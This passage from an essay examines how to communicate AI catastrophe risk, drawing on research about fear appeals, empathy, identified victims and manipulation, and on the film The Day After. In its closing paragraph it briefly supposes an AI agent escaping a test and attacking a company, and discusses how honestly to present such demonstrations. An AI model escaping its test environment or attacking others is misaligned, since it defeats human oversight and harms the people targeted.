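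A talk on the same subject had a larger effect on a far more selective audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it.

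The audience had chosen to come and was already much more worried than the public. The survey also had no comparison group and could not show whether the higher estimates lasted or were more accurate. Still, it suggests that an hour or two of argument can raise newcomers' estimates more than reading five headlines does.

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI system supplied the structure and physical detail of an imagined future, and participants supplied the first-person perspective and the emotion. The aim was to make distant policy risks involving satellites and science funding feel close. The exercise produced a feeling of closeness more reliably than it changed attitudes. People who felt closer to the scenario also differed more in their attitudes, and this link was about 1.5 times as strong for satellites as for science funding. The paper suggests that attitudes to science funding were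 more settled, since political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in them as in attitudes to satellites.

It isn't clear which of these subjects AI catastrophe resembles. Party loyalty doesn't seem to have fixed people's views of the danger yet, but those views hardly changed over fourteen months of alarming news, so they may be settled for other reasons.

### Fear with something to do

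*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that messages designed to frighten had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger. Health campaigners have long worried that frightening people makes them turn away, but the study found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

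A small early experiment suggests that a little fear and an easy next step prompt more people to act than a lot of fear alone. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing the health centre and advice on planning a visit. About 28% of them got a tetanus shot, compared with 3% of those who had only read a warning. The more frightening booklet did not lead to more shots than the milder one, and nobody who got the practical instructions without a warning got a shot.

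Anti-nuclear campaigners struggled to find an action people could take that matched the danger. Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote a magazine article warning that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. According to Powell, a box headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO" invited readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Powell points out how small this was compared with the catastrophe Sagan described.

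He also cites a study by Diamond and Bachman of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, which separated concern from despair. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics, while those who thought that annihilation was likely and humanity would probably not survive tended to be less interested. Concern and despair were unrelated, so a campaign could raise either one or both. The correlations don't show whether despair made students less interested in politics, since students who already felt alienated may have been more likely to expect the worst.

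Some people tried to suppress their fear of nuclear war. In a 1981 poll that Powell quotes, 18% of Americans said they often thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. This suppression is much closer to Lifton's numbing than to Slovic's, so more frightening images would probably not help.

Most research on fear concerns steps that people can take alone, such as getting a vaccine. Preventing an AI catastrophe depends on governments and companies, so the equivalent step is political, such as asking a senator to support a particular bill before a scheduled vote. One letter has a small effect, but the writer can see what it is for, whereas a warning that ends by telling people to be aware gives them nothing specific to do.

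### Feeling for the wrong thing

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that we should not try to move people this way at all. He defines empathy as feeling what another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He thinks it favours people who are attractive, nearby or like ourselves. In an experiment he discusses, people heard about a sick girl called Sheri on a waiting list for treatment. Those told to imagine her feelings were much more willing to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more.

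Bloom also imagines a vaccine that makes one child seriously ill but saves a dozen others. Anyone who feels the sick child's pain will want to stop the vaccinations. The children who would die as a result are statistical victims, and nobody can empathise with them because nobody knows who they are.

The same problem could arise with AI. Vivid cases could push policy towards more or less development, so campaigners can't assume that such cases will help them. A government might respond to a named patient harmed by an AI-designed drug by halting research that would have saved thousands of others. It might also respond to a named patient waiting for such a drug by dropping a precaution against a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

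The availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe can also misdirect effort. Parents would probably have been just as alarmed about Alar if the risk had been a tenth as large.

Slovic's work suggests the reply that we need feeling to motivate us and analysis to decide where our effort should go. Bloom would accept part of this, because he thinks we can wish others well and want to help them without sharing their pain, and that this kind of compassion is easier to combine with reasoning.

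The Somalia experiment partly supports Bloom. Viewers who felt more upset gave more, and so did viewers who felt a stronger moral responsibility to help. Feeling close to people in Somalia did not reliably predict giving once the researchers controlled for the other feelings. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a sense of duty may motivate people about as well as distress does.

Slovic's reply is hard to carry out because analysis has to guide feeling without destroying it. Small and colleagues' lesson about identified victims made people give less to Rokia and no more to anyone else. It probably helps to use feeling and analysis at different times. The Swedish donors who signed up for monthly payments acted on a photograph, and the Red Cross then decided how to spend the money. In politics, a vivid case might draw attention to a danger, and officials should then compare the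 possible precautions side by side, because people pay more attention to numbers when they compare options that way. Officials may not have time for this in the month after a disaster.

### Informing people about someone who does not exist

Campaigners against a future harm have to invent their victims, which makes it easier to mislead people. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein proposes that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. An emotional message can engage that capacity. For example, a true account of what radiation does to the body is upsetting, but people need that information to judge a nuclear policy.

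*The Day After* is a mixed case. ABC presented the film as apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". The screenwriter's sources, which included government reports, all stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be or favoured disarmament. But the film's main point, that Americans could not ride out a nuclear war in a ditch covered with a door, was true, and it needed saying because a Defense Department official had claimed otherwise. ABC then broadcast a discussion in which Henry Kissinger and the conservative writer William F. Buckley could attack the film and audience members could ask questions, so viewers who stayed had a fair chance to think about what they had seen.

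The film also showed what a nuclear war would be like but left open how likely one was. In 1983 nobody disputed that the missiles existed or what they could do. A story about an AI catastrophe usually has to show the steps that lead to it, and specialists disagree about whether those steps are possible. The details that make such a story convincing can also make it seem more likely than it is. A writer can correct for this by estimating the probability, presenting other ways events might go, and saying which steps specialists dispute, but this will make the story less gripping.

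Invented victims need to be labelled as invented. A realistic picture of a child killed by AI in 2035 would probably move some viewers, but any who took her for a real victim would be responding to a false belief. The charity in Small and Loewenstein's experiment could truthfully say that it had chosen a family, but nobody can truthfully say that the victims of a future catastrophe have been chosen. Writers can truthfully tell readers that extinction would kill them and their children, who already exist. This is legitimate if the writer also gives the probability, but exaggerating that probability would be cruel.

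Demonstrations with real AI systems avoid some of these problems, because they show something that happened. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks a company, a recording of it is evidence. But the people who run a demonstration choose the test, the instructions and the run they show. A legislator who sees an agent escape once should also hear whether it escaped in one run in two or one in two hundred, and whether anyone had told it to try.
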